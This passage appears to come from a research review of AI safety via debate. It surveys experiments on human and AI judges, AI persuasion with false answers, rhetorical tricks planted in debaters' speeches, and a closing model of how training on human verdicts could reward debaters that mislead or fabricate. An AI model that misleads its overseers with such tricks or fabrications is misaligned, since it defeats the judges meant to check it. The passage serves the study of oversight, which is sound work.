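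In a second comparison, Carro and colleagues showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for its belief and one against it. In contrast to the first comparison, GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may make a model's arguments more elaborate. Together, the two comparisons are weak evidence that the wrong side argues badly, and the experiment had no human judges or questions with correct answers.

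### AI persuaders against human persuaders

More recent models can mislead people in conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

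| Persuader | Followed when truthful | Followed when deceptive | Accuracy after truthful advice | Accuracy after deceptive advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 85% | 35% | 78% | 62% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time. Averaged across truthful and deceptive advice, accuracy was about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human persuader, so an adviser who was wrong half the time was no help overall. Claude persuaded quiz takers of false answers more often than the paid humans did, but they still rejected its false answers more often than they accepted them. They also grew more suspicious with experience. Claude's success rate with false answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate with true answers did not fall significantly.

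The human persuaders in that study were ordinary online workers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after an online text chat. The debaters had helped choose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

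Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, though the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the human debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human length and speed. Without limits, it wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had initially written 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in an average conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the study's conditions, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely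 correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied.

A debater could therefore plausibly mislead judges by making many claims regardless of their accuracy. Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words in their experiments, which left little room for this. In one of their smaller tests, they allowed 300 to 350 words per argument, and people still judged at least 86% of the debates correctly. But both sides had the longer limit, the software checked the quotations, and the preference model selected arguments to convince another language model. A debater that has learned to overwhelm people with claims would be a harder test, because an honest opponent may need more words to refute a false claim than it takes to make one.

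The AI persuaders in the policy chats also had no opponent, and the questions had no correct answer. The chats show that current models are skilled persuaders, but not that they would be convincing when lying about the correct answer, or that they would win when an equally skilled model can reply. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues), Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, took part in 100 formal written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Human raters who did not know which side was the AI gave it 51.2% of the wins. Having an opponent may have cancelled most of the AI's advantage, or Llama may have been less persuasive than the newer models.

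## Judges who already hold a belief about the answer

The experiments that used obscure science fiction stories could not show how debate affects a judge who already believes the wrong answer, because judges had no prior opinion on questions such as why a spy in a story sells ammunition. Two later studies were able to test this. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with opposing views about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues (2026) chose technologies that few people know well, such as exascale supercomputers, and recorded what each judge believed before the debate.

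### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman and colleagues sorted American participants into mainstream and sceptical groups by their existing views. The participants then judged factual claims in debates and consultancies, in which GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The COVID-19 part of the study had 68 judges, 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Judges assessed about 70% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate, roughly ten points more than after consultancy. On climate claims, Rahman and colleagues found a smaller advantage for debate, about four points. Debate's advantage on the COVID-19 claims was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, though the sceptics' figure is not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

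Both figures compare debate with consultancy, and the gap between them comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Compared with what the judges had believed beforehand, debate improved accuracy by about seven points in each group, and the groups ended up almost equally accurate. These results don't support the conclusion that the sceptics resisted the truth, as belief bias predicts.

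Rahman and colleagues suggest that mainstream judges benefited most from hearing competing evidence. Mainstream judges may also have trusted a lone adviser more readily, which would hurt them whenever the adviser was wrong, but the experiment did not test this. The difference between the two groups in debate's lead over consultancy could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Comparing the two groups is also an imprecise way to measure belief bias. They gained about as much from debate and finished about level, so they must have started about level too. Sceptical views on the pandemic evidently did not make people much more likely to be wrong about these particular claims. A more precise test would follow the judges who started out wrong about a claim and count how many changed their minds.

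Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the persuasion strategies in each session. Debaters presented conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of debates. Appeals to empathy or personal stories were rare, so judges could not have spotted the wrong side by an emotional style of argument. Consultants defending a false answer appealed to critical thinking slightly more often than those defending a true one (20% versus 15% with sceptical judges, and 23% versus 15% with mainstream judges).

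The researchers also gave GPT-4o personas that copied the human judges' demographics and beliefs. These AI judges were right up to 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the people they imitated, and Rahman and colleagues propose them as supervisors. They are less useful for studying how people go wrong, because the personas reproduced little of each person's pattern of mistakes. In debates, an AI judge agreed with the matching person on 66% of claims, but two judges with these accuracies would agree on about 61% even if their errors were independent.

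### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

For each of ten technologies, Carro and colleagues wrote two opposing general statements, then two opposing answers to each of ten narrower questions. For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement is that people have built them, and the false one is that nobody has built a reliable one. One narrower question is about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer is that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

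The researchers asked each human judge which general statement was correct, rather than planting false beliefs. When one answer was too common, they removed some of those responses at random to make the groups more equal in size. Judges who held the false general belief were also more likely to choose the false specific answer. The two beliefs matched about 67% of the time.

Participants then picked a specific answer, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. The debate had three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn the debaters' habits the way the judges at New York University had. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept 507 responses, excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

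The debaters in these debates had an advantage over the judge because they knew more about the subject. No source text was hidden from the judge, and no software checked quotations. In the debate about American policy, the debater defending the correct answer cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The opponent, writing at the same time and without having seen that argument, claimed, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde could rely only on what the debaters said.

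Carro and colleagues probably made the wrong side's job harder by requiring each debater to argue consistently with the matching general statement. They did this because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words. The wrong-side debater therefore had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed, when a smaller lie about American policy might have been easier to defend. The researchers acknowledge that assigned statements show how debate performs on average, not how it would perform against a debater looking for the falsehoods that are easiest to make convincing.

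The researchers wrote the statements, and no domain expert checked them. One general statement marked as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. A well-informed person could dispute this, depending on what counts as an organ, and the researchers would record that person as holding a false belief.

### How many judges changed their minds

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate experiment. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before a group discussion, so their verdicts measure the same effect. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and the p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

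| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.028 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 1.0 |

The 16-point improvement is the largest of the three debate results and the only significant one, but that group also started unusually low, which left it more room to improve. The combined result is the better estimate of the debates' effect. Across all 324 people who read a debate, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. This improvement is very unlikely to be chance, since 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one.

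The wrong side won 42% of verdicts in the main debate experiment, mostly from judges who had started with the wrong answer. Of the 39 judges who ended with the wrong answer, 35 had started with it. Across the three groups, the figure was 109 out of 134. A debater defending a wrong answer that the judge already favours may therefore only need to keep the judge from changing sides.

General beliefs affected judges' initial answers more than how readily they changed their minds. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among the 45 judges with the false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 with the true one. Neither improvement is significant on its own, and the first group had far more wrong answers to correct. Of the judges who began with the wrong specific answer, about a third in each group switched to the right one (13 of the 36 with the false general belief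 and 6 of the 18 with the true one). A false general belief therefore did not visibly make judges harder to correct, though the numbers are small.

Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and the judges' beliefs were weak before the debate, with an average confidence of only 58 out of 100. The less confident judges improved by about four points more than the others, as one would expect if firm beliefs are harder to change, but this difference was not significant. A person with a political or personal stake in the answer might be much harder to persuade.

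### Debate against consultancy

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, both toward the right answer and away from it. Of the 41 people who began with the right answer, 18 gave it up after talking to a consultant, compared with 4 of 38 in the main debate experiment. Having an opposing debater seems to have protected judges from being talked out of correct beliefs.

These results do not prove that debate is better than consultancy, even though only debate significantly improved accuracy. Final accuracy was 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, and with samples of this size, that gap is compatible with anything from a six-point advantage for consultancy to a 24-point advantage for debate. The change in accuracy was almost 19 points more favorable for debate, but ten of those points are due to the debate group starting lower. The consultancy group contained 48 people with the true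 general belief and only 32 with the false one, which helps explain why it started higher. Consultancy judges could also question their adviser, while debate judges read a finished transcript.

Another experiment tested whether what people learned from a debate carried over to related questions. For example, after reading about American policy on supersonic flight, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one. The difference was not significant, and the related question may have been easier.

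Carro and colleagues think the benefit carries over, because accuracy on the related questions was almost the same as on the questions debated. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit may not carry over at all. Judges with the true general belief did slightly worse on the second question (70.7%) than on the first (73.2%).

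### Using confidence as a filter

A supervisor who doesn't need a verdict on every question could keep only the confident ones. Carro and colleagues tried this with verdicts that people gave alone or before discussing the debate with others. Overall, these verdicts were right 61.3% of the time. Keeping only those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy to 74.0%, and a threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0%.

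The higher threshold discards almost three-quarters of the verdicts, and one in four of those that remain is still wrong. In the story debates run by Khan and colleagues, judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. They had practised for weeks, the software had verified the quotations, and they reported confidence as a probability, so the two thresholds aren't equivalent. But the difference shows that a threshold chosen in one setting may not be safe in another.

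Confidence is also easy to raise without improving accuracy. In the technology study, consultancy increased average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. Debate increased confidence from 58 to 68. A confidence filter applied to the consultancy verdicts would have kept many from judges whom a lone adviser had convinced of something false.

People can become more confident in a wrong answer even when they check it themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answers and could research them online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the incorrect ones.

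These participants knew that the model was usually right, so they had a reason to believe its answer before seeing any evidence about the question. Judges of real AI debates could be in the same position if they know or can guess which answer the model favours. The main experiment did not include a debate, but in a smaller one that did, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar topics, and half of them also read one argument for each answer. They were right 73% of the time with the arguments and 69% without them, while GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues found no significant benefit from the arguments, and the participants would have done at least as well by accepting GPT-3.5's answers.

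### Discussion and voting

Several judges might correct each other's mistakes, so Carro and colleagues also tested discussion and voting. Groups of two to four people discussed the question in an online chat after reading the debate. A researcher opened the chat, posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to contribute, and closed it after three to ten minutes. Discussion raised average confidence from 66 to 71 but did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Seven people switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right.

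In another version, each participant discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, without being told what they were talking to. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Discussion with the models also did not improve accuracy significantly more than discussion among people.

Majority voting gave better results. The researchers used existing verdicts to form 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate, and compared each group's majority verdict before and after the debate.

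| Voting rule | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Much of this 19-point gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. The same people, counted one by one, improved by about 13 points. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

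3p<sup>2</sup> − 2p<sup>3</sup>.

For p = 45%, this gives 42.5%, and for p = 58%, it gives 61.9%. A 13-point improvement in individual judges' accuracy thus becomes a 19-point improvement in the majority's, because voting moves accuracy further from 50%. Voting would therefore lower accuracy on any question where the wrong side persuades most judges.

Weighting votes by confidence made little difference. After the debate, weighted voting gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority. It was also two groups ahead before the debate, so debate improved both by the same amount. The significant results compare each voting rule before and after the debate. They don't establish that voting beats a single judge, or that weighted votes beat unweighted ones.

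Voting also failed to remove errors that most of a group shared. In groups where most members held the true general belief, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time after the debate. Where most held the false one, it was right 44.4% of the time, up from 19.4% before the debate. A later theory of juries covers how to choose judges whose errors differ.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiments with language models as judges. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so this time the researchers introduced false beliefs by writing them into the models' instructions. Without such instructions, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the decline was not significant.

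When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, whereas people with false beliefs became more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instructions, also improved, from 3.5% to 20.2%. Results from one AI judge therefore don't reliably predict even how other AI judges will perform.

The researchers also formed panels of three or seven models that read a debate and then discussed it. On each panel, a narrow majority held either the true or the false belief. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others contained several different models with different demographic personas. The table shows how often judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answer during the discussion.

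| Panel | Outnumbered judges who gave up the right answer | Outnumbered judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, made up of copies of the same judge, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave way to the majority more often than outnumbered judges with the wrong one, even though those with the right answer had been more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge debate's assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The evidence is thin, because the difference in three-judge panels was not significant after accounting for confidence (p = 0.22). Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, and the contrast between mixed and uniform panels was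 significant with seven judges but not with three.

Outnumbered judges sometimes conformed to the majority. In panels of three copies, 25.1% of them changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Both differences were significant. Forcing agreement also significantly reduced accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that began with a correct majority ended up with the wrong answer more often.

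Discussion significantly improved the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers can't say whether the different models or the different personas made the difference, because they changed both together. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the methods.

The assigned beliefs may also explain why wrong answers were sometimes more resistant to change. A model told to take a false view may keep defending it to follow its instructions rather than because the arguments for it are persuasive. Carro and colleagues told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and acknowledge that a model could interpret these instructions as contradictory. The people in the discussion groups had no such instructions, and they abandoned the right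 answer almost exactly as often as they adopted it.

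## Detective-story debates with planted rhetorical tricks

Earlier researchers looked for the causes of wrong verdicts by reading failed debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment instead in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They rewrote one side's speeches in a finished debate to include a particular rhetorical move, then measured how much more often people chose that side.

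### Building the debates

The debates concern four short detective stories with known culprits. In *The Diamond Necklace*, a hostess, Eleanor, leaves a necklace on her bed during a dinner party and later finds it gone. The thief is Fiona Duncan, a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the thick carpet. The wrong side accuses Colonel Barrow, whose coat has very large pockets. The pockets are weak evidence because Eleanor hung the coat in a closet when he arrived. For each story, the researchers had the wrong side accuse the innocent person whom readers on a puzzle website had suspected most.

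Two language models debate, making three speeches each. The first speech gives facts that favour the speaker's side without arguing from them, the second accuses a suspect, and the third answers the opponent's accusation. Side A always speaks before side B. The debaters may interpret the facts but not invent any. The judges cannot ask questions and know the story only from what the debaters tell them.

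For each of four stories, Liu and colleagues generated one plain debate as a baseline and 16 altered versions, for a total of 68 debates. Each altered version gave one side one of four rhetorical moves, in one of two variants. A language model rewrote only that side's accusation and rebuttal, leaving the openings and all the opponent's speeches unchanged. In half of the altered debates, the side using the move was the one accusing the real culprit.

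A language model scored every debate on a rubric adapted from competitive debating, and each side needed at least 27 out of 30 points. Six language models then judged each altered debate. The researchers kept it only if at least one of the six switched from its baseline verdict to the side using the move, and none switched the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and showed each person one debate. Judges earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit. The researchers excluded two people who could not say what had happened in the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words per minute, a limit they had not preregistered. Of the remaining 369 judges, 72 read a baseline debate and 297 read an altered one.

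### The four moves

Some of the names for these moves come from research on AI judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in language models that evaluate text, lists a preference for longer answers and a tendency to overlook fallacies. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, an earlier research plan by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, also proposed studying confirmation bias, but the group left it out of the experiment because a writer can't easily trigger it through text alone.

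The instructions for the model that rewrote the speeches define each move and illustrate it:

- **Anchoring.** The debater picks one point from the opening and keeps returning to it as the standard for everything else. In the sample text, a critic calls a team's missed first deadline the central concern, accepts that later improvements deserve consideration, and then measures them against the missed deadline.
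- **Jargon.** The debater describes ordinary facts in technical or legal terms that add no information. A one-day delay becomes "a downstream scheduling variance caused by two upstream task overruns".
- **Length.** The debater says more in support of the same conclusion. The short sample says that muddy footprints connect a man named Daniel to a garden. The long one adds that a broken latch shows someone came through the rear gate, and that a witness saw Daniel near it.
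- **Fallacy.** The debater relies on one of seven common errors of reasoning.

| Fallacy | Sample argument, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Hasty generalisation | The defendant once lost his temper with a coworker, which shows what he was capable of that night |
| Straw man | The defence doubts one timestamp, so it wants the court to ignore all electronic evidence |
| False dilemma | Either the defendant was at the scene or the witness made up the entire encounter |
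| Post hoc (after this, therefore because of this) | The witness changed her story after meeting the defence lawyers, so the meeting explains the change |
| Genetic fallacy | A laboratory funded by insurers invented this forensic test, so its result is worthless |
| Moral equivalence | Filing evidence late is no different from destroying it |
| Begging the question | The explanation was meant to mislead the police, because it was a dishonest explanation |

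The length move is a doubtful example of a misleading trick, because the longer speeches contain an extra reason with its own facts from the story. A judge who finds two reasons more convincing than one may be weighing the evidence properly. A cleaner test would have used longer speeches that made the same argument in more words.

### Separating the effect of a move from the effect of the truth

If the moves had appeared only on the wrong side, a judge who followed them and a judge who misunderstood the story would have looked the same. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded which side each judge chose, regardless of whether it was correct, and fitted this model:

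logit P(A) = a + bX

P(A) is the probability that a judge chooses side A, and its logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(P(A) / (1 − P(A))). X is +1 when side A uses a move, −1 when side B does and 0 when neither does. The constant a measures any general preference for side A, and b measures how much the move shifts the judge toward the side that uses it.

Suppose every judge always identified the culprit. Side A accuses the culprit in two of the four stories, so about half of the judges would choose A whether A or B used the move. The estimate of b would then be about zero, even though the truth decided every choice. If judges ignored the truth and always followed the move, they would choose A every time A used it and never when B did, and b would be very large. A general preference for the first speaker doesn't affect b, because side A speaks first in every debate.

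The estimates were a = 0.448 and b = 0.366, which give a 69.3% probability of choosing side A when A uses a move and 52.0% when B does. The average shift towards the side using the move is half the difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The model treats the verdicts as independent although they concern only four stories, so the interval is a poor guide to how the effect might vary with other stories.

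### What the moves did to accuracy

Readers can also use the published counts to calculate how often the human judges identified the culprit and to compare them with the six AI judges that screened the debates.

| Which side used a move | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side | About 60% | 78% |
| Neither | 51% | 54% |
| Wrong side | About 43% | 28% |

The wrong side won about 57% of human verdicts when it used a rhetorical trick, 49% when neither side did, and 40% when the correct side did. The AI judges appear far easier to sway, but the researchers kept only debates that had swayed at least one of them, which exaggerates the effect on AI judges. This selection affects the human figures less, because human verdicts didn't influence which debates were kept. But the tricks had all already worked on at least one AI judge, so typical jargon or a typical fallacy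 might have less effect on people.

Human judges did no better than guessing even when the debates contained no planted trick. In the story debates with hidden texts, people were right 84% to 88% of the time. The detective debates were shorter, contained no verified quotations and often depended on weak clues. In *The Missing Briefcase*, a detective rules out one train porter as a master thief partly because the porter forgot a passenger's name. One judge chose by instinct, writing that there wasn't enough evidence against either porter.

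Rhetorical moves may matter most when the evidence leaves judges undecided. If a move had the same effect on the odds in a setting where judges are right 88% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 84% when the wrong side used it. Nobody has tested whether the effect would be the same there, and stronger evidence could make judges less responsive to style.

The raw choices also depart from the model's assumption that a move helps either side equally. Judges chose side A 71% of the time when neither side used a move (the baseline), 67% when A did and 50% when B did. A move thus seemed to do nothing for A, who spoke first, and to give B 21 points. The model predicts 61% for the baseline, ten points below the observed share. With only 72 baseline judges, this mismatch could be due to chance (p is about 0.06, calculated from the counts). It hardly affects the 8.6-point average, which comes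 from comparing debates where A used the move with debates where B did.

### The moves compared

| Move | Judges | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Fallacy | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |

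All four estimates are in the same direction, but none is significant alone, even before correcting for the number of tests. They also don't establish a ranking, because differences this small would be unsurprising if all four moves worked equally well (p = 0.956). Reliably detecting an effect of about nine points would take roughly 250 judges per move, more than three times as many as the researchers had. The fallacy estimate also averages over seven different errors in only 16 debates, so it cannot show which errors people overlook.

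The length move added evidence as well as words, so the pooled result might depend on it. The other three moves average 7.8 points, and a rough combination of their separate tests gives a p-value of about 0.02. Style and faulty reasoning therefore probably influenced judges even without added evidence, though the support for this is weaker than for the pooled result.

### Whether judges noticed

After giving a verdict, judges rated how noticeable biased debating had been. Those who had noticed any then said which side had seemed more biased and what it had done. Some bias was reported by 55% of judges who read an altered debate and 49% of those who read a baseline debate with none planted. Only 30% of judges named the side that had used the move, and 11% also identified the move. They recognised length most often, in 21% of cases, compared with about 8% for each of the other moves.

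Judges who identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, while the rest voted for it 63% of the time (p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that people who recognise a trick may discount the argument. But judges answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, so voting against a side could also have made them readier to call it biased. An experiment could separate these explanations by warning a random half of the judges about the tricks before they read the debate.

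Judges who named the manipulated side were about as accurate as the others (52% against 51%). The correct side used the move in half of the altered debates, so a judge who distrusted whichever side used it would reject the correct side about as often as the wrong one. Spotting a move helps a judge find the truth only if debaters use it more often when they are wrong.

Judges who said they were familiar with the bias used in their debate still followed the manipulated side as often as the others. Judges very familiar with detective stories and puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity, a difference that is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

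Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. In altered debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of having chosen the manipulated side, though this result was again only just significant (p = 0.048). Keeping only confident verdicts would not have helped here, although it had raised accuracy to about 75% in the technology debates by Carro and colleagues.

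### Judges who cited physical evidence

About two-thirds of the judges explained their verdicts, and two researchers sorted 242 explanations by the main reason given. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for the others (86 of 186). Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help them.

The advantage comes almost entirely from *The Diamond Necklace*, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, but only 4 of the other 16 were. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, judges who cited it were right slightly less often than the rest (63% against 76%). The two remaining stories supplied three of the 56 cases.

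Even in the necklace story, part of the difference may come from how the researchers sorted the explanations, because the category partly depended on which suspect a judge had chosen. The main physical clue is the marks left by Fiona's heels, so a judge who cites it has usually accepted the case against her. Many judges who blamed the colonel mentioned his large pockets, and the researchers classed their explanations under opportunity.

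Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from the rhetorical tricks. In altered debates, judges who cited physical evidence chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained their verdicts. Debaters can apply jargon or an anchor to a physical clue as easily as to a motive.

### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the baseline debates alone, the figures were 75% and 32%. These differences are larger than the effect of any planted move, but the effect of speaking order can't be separated from differences between the stories, because the correct side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two.

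Readers of the puzzle website and AI judges also judged these mysteries, and their verdicts give some idea of how hard each one was. The website's readers voted on who was guilty after reading the full story. The table shows what share of their votes for the two suspects in each debate went to the culprit, along with the AI judges' verdicts on the baseline debate. The human accuracy figures cover only judges who explained their verdicts.

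| Story | Correct side spoke | Website readers' guilty votes for the culprit | AI judges right | Human judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 3 of 6 | 29% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 5 of 6 | 51% |

Neither group found the last two stories harder than the first two, so a real advantage for the first speaker is more plausible. But the debates contain only a few selected facts, so a mystery that is easy to solve from the full story could be hard to solve from the debate, and four stories are too few to average out such differences. The AI judges may also prefer one position.

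The group had earlier planned to measure anchoring partly by speaking position, because anchoring usually means giving too much weight to whatever one hears first. An advantage for the first speaker would fit that definition better than the planted move, which begins only after both sides have presented their facts.

Experiments with AI models have found that speaking order can favour either the earlier or the later speaker. In some of their 2025 debates on questions of opinion, Carro and colleagues let the second debater read the first one's argument before replying. The AI judge significantly favoured the second debater in five of six pairings of models. In *When Order Matters* (2026), AI agents of different ability took turns answering questions, and those that spoke first had more influence on the group's final answer. Those agents were contributing to a joint answer rather than defending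 assigned sides.

The second debater in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had an extra chance to attack in every round. Side B in the detective debates spoke last but had little of this advantage, because the model wrote each rebuttal from a fixed summary of the opposing accusation, without seeing the accusation's wording. This might explain why the effect of speaking order differs in direction between the two studies, though one used human judges and the other an AI judge.

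The usual remedy is to have both debaters write at the same time and then show each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with the technology debates. The order of the detective debates would have been easy to reverse, since neither side's speeches depended on the other's exact words. If half the judges for each story had read the speeches in reverse order, the researchers could have measured the effect of speaking order separately from the difficulty of the story.

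### Moves that nobody answered

The researchers reused the opponent's speeches from the baseline debate, so its rebuttal answered the original accusation and ignored the planted anchor, jargon or fallacy. A debater facing a straw man would normally reply that they had never made the claim. Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can sway people even when the other side has an opportunity to respond, but in their debates the other side could not respond to the planted rhetoric.

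This limitation is more serious than the small number of stories, because the argument for using debate depends on the opponent being able to expose bad arguments. The 8.6-point shift measures the effect of a trick that the opponent did not answer. A reply might remove that effect, or it might do little, as in the two-turn written debates, where adding counter-arguments barely changed the rate of wrong verdicts. Testing this would only require generating a new rebuttal from an opponent that had read the altered speech.

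Only one side used a planted trick in each altered debate. Two debaters trained on the same verdicts could both adopt the trick, and its effects might then largely cancel out. This may be one reason Khan and colleagues saw no clear harm to human judges when they selected both debaters' arguments for persuasiveness.

The debaters also used these moves because the researchers told them to. The experiment shows that human judges can reward a move by either side, but it involved no training, so it cannot show whether a debater rewarded for winning would discover these moves on its own.

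## What a model learns when human verdicts are the reward

In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, planted tricks shifted human verdicts by an average of 8.6 points. In theory, training on such verdicts should lead debaters to use these tricks without being told to, and several experiments with human feedback outside debate help test this.

### Why a misleading move pays on either side

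Suppose that a misleading move, such as jargon, has the same effect on the judge whichever side uses it. The log-odds that the correct side wins are then

log-odds = a + b(m<sub>c</sub> − m<sub>w</sub>).

The constant a measures how strongly the rest of the debate favours the correct side, and b measures how strong the move is. The variable m<sub>c</sub> is 1 if the debater on the correct side uses the move and 0 otherwise, and m<sub>w</sub> is the same for the debater on the wrong side.

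The table is illustrative and combines numbers from two experiments. The assumed 88% win rate for the correct side without the move comes from the main human test by Khan and colleagues, and b = 0.366 comes from the detective debates.

| Share of debates the correct side wins | Wrong side argues plainly | Wrong side uses the move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side argues plainly | 88% | 84% |
| Correct side uses the move | 91% | 88% |

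Using the move raises a debater's win rate by three or four percentage points, whatever the opponent does. Verdicts therefore reward the move whichever answer a model has to defend, and training should lead both debaters to use it. Once both do, the effects cancel and the judges' accuracy returns to 88%.

The cancellation may be imperfect. In the raw choices from the detective debates, a move seemed to help the second speaker far more than the first. A move can also take up space. If both debaters use 50 of their 150 words on jargon, they have less room for quotations, so the judge sees less evidence and *a* falls.

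Other moves help only one side, so they cannot cancel. A debater defending the truth has real evidence and gains little by inventing more. Evading a question helps mainly the debater who has something to hide. For a move of this kind, the model becomes

log-odds = a − c × m<sub>w</sub>,

where c is the strength of the move. If it halves the correct side's odds, accuracy falls from 88% to 79%, and the correct debater cannot restore it by copying the move. A model that trains on both sides could learn to fabricate only when it has to defend the wrong answer, since it has usually read the source text and can tell which answer that is.

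### How training amplifies a small advantage

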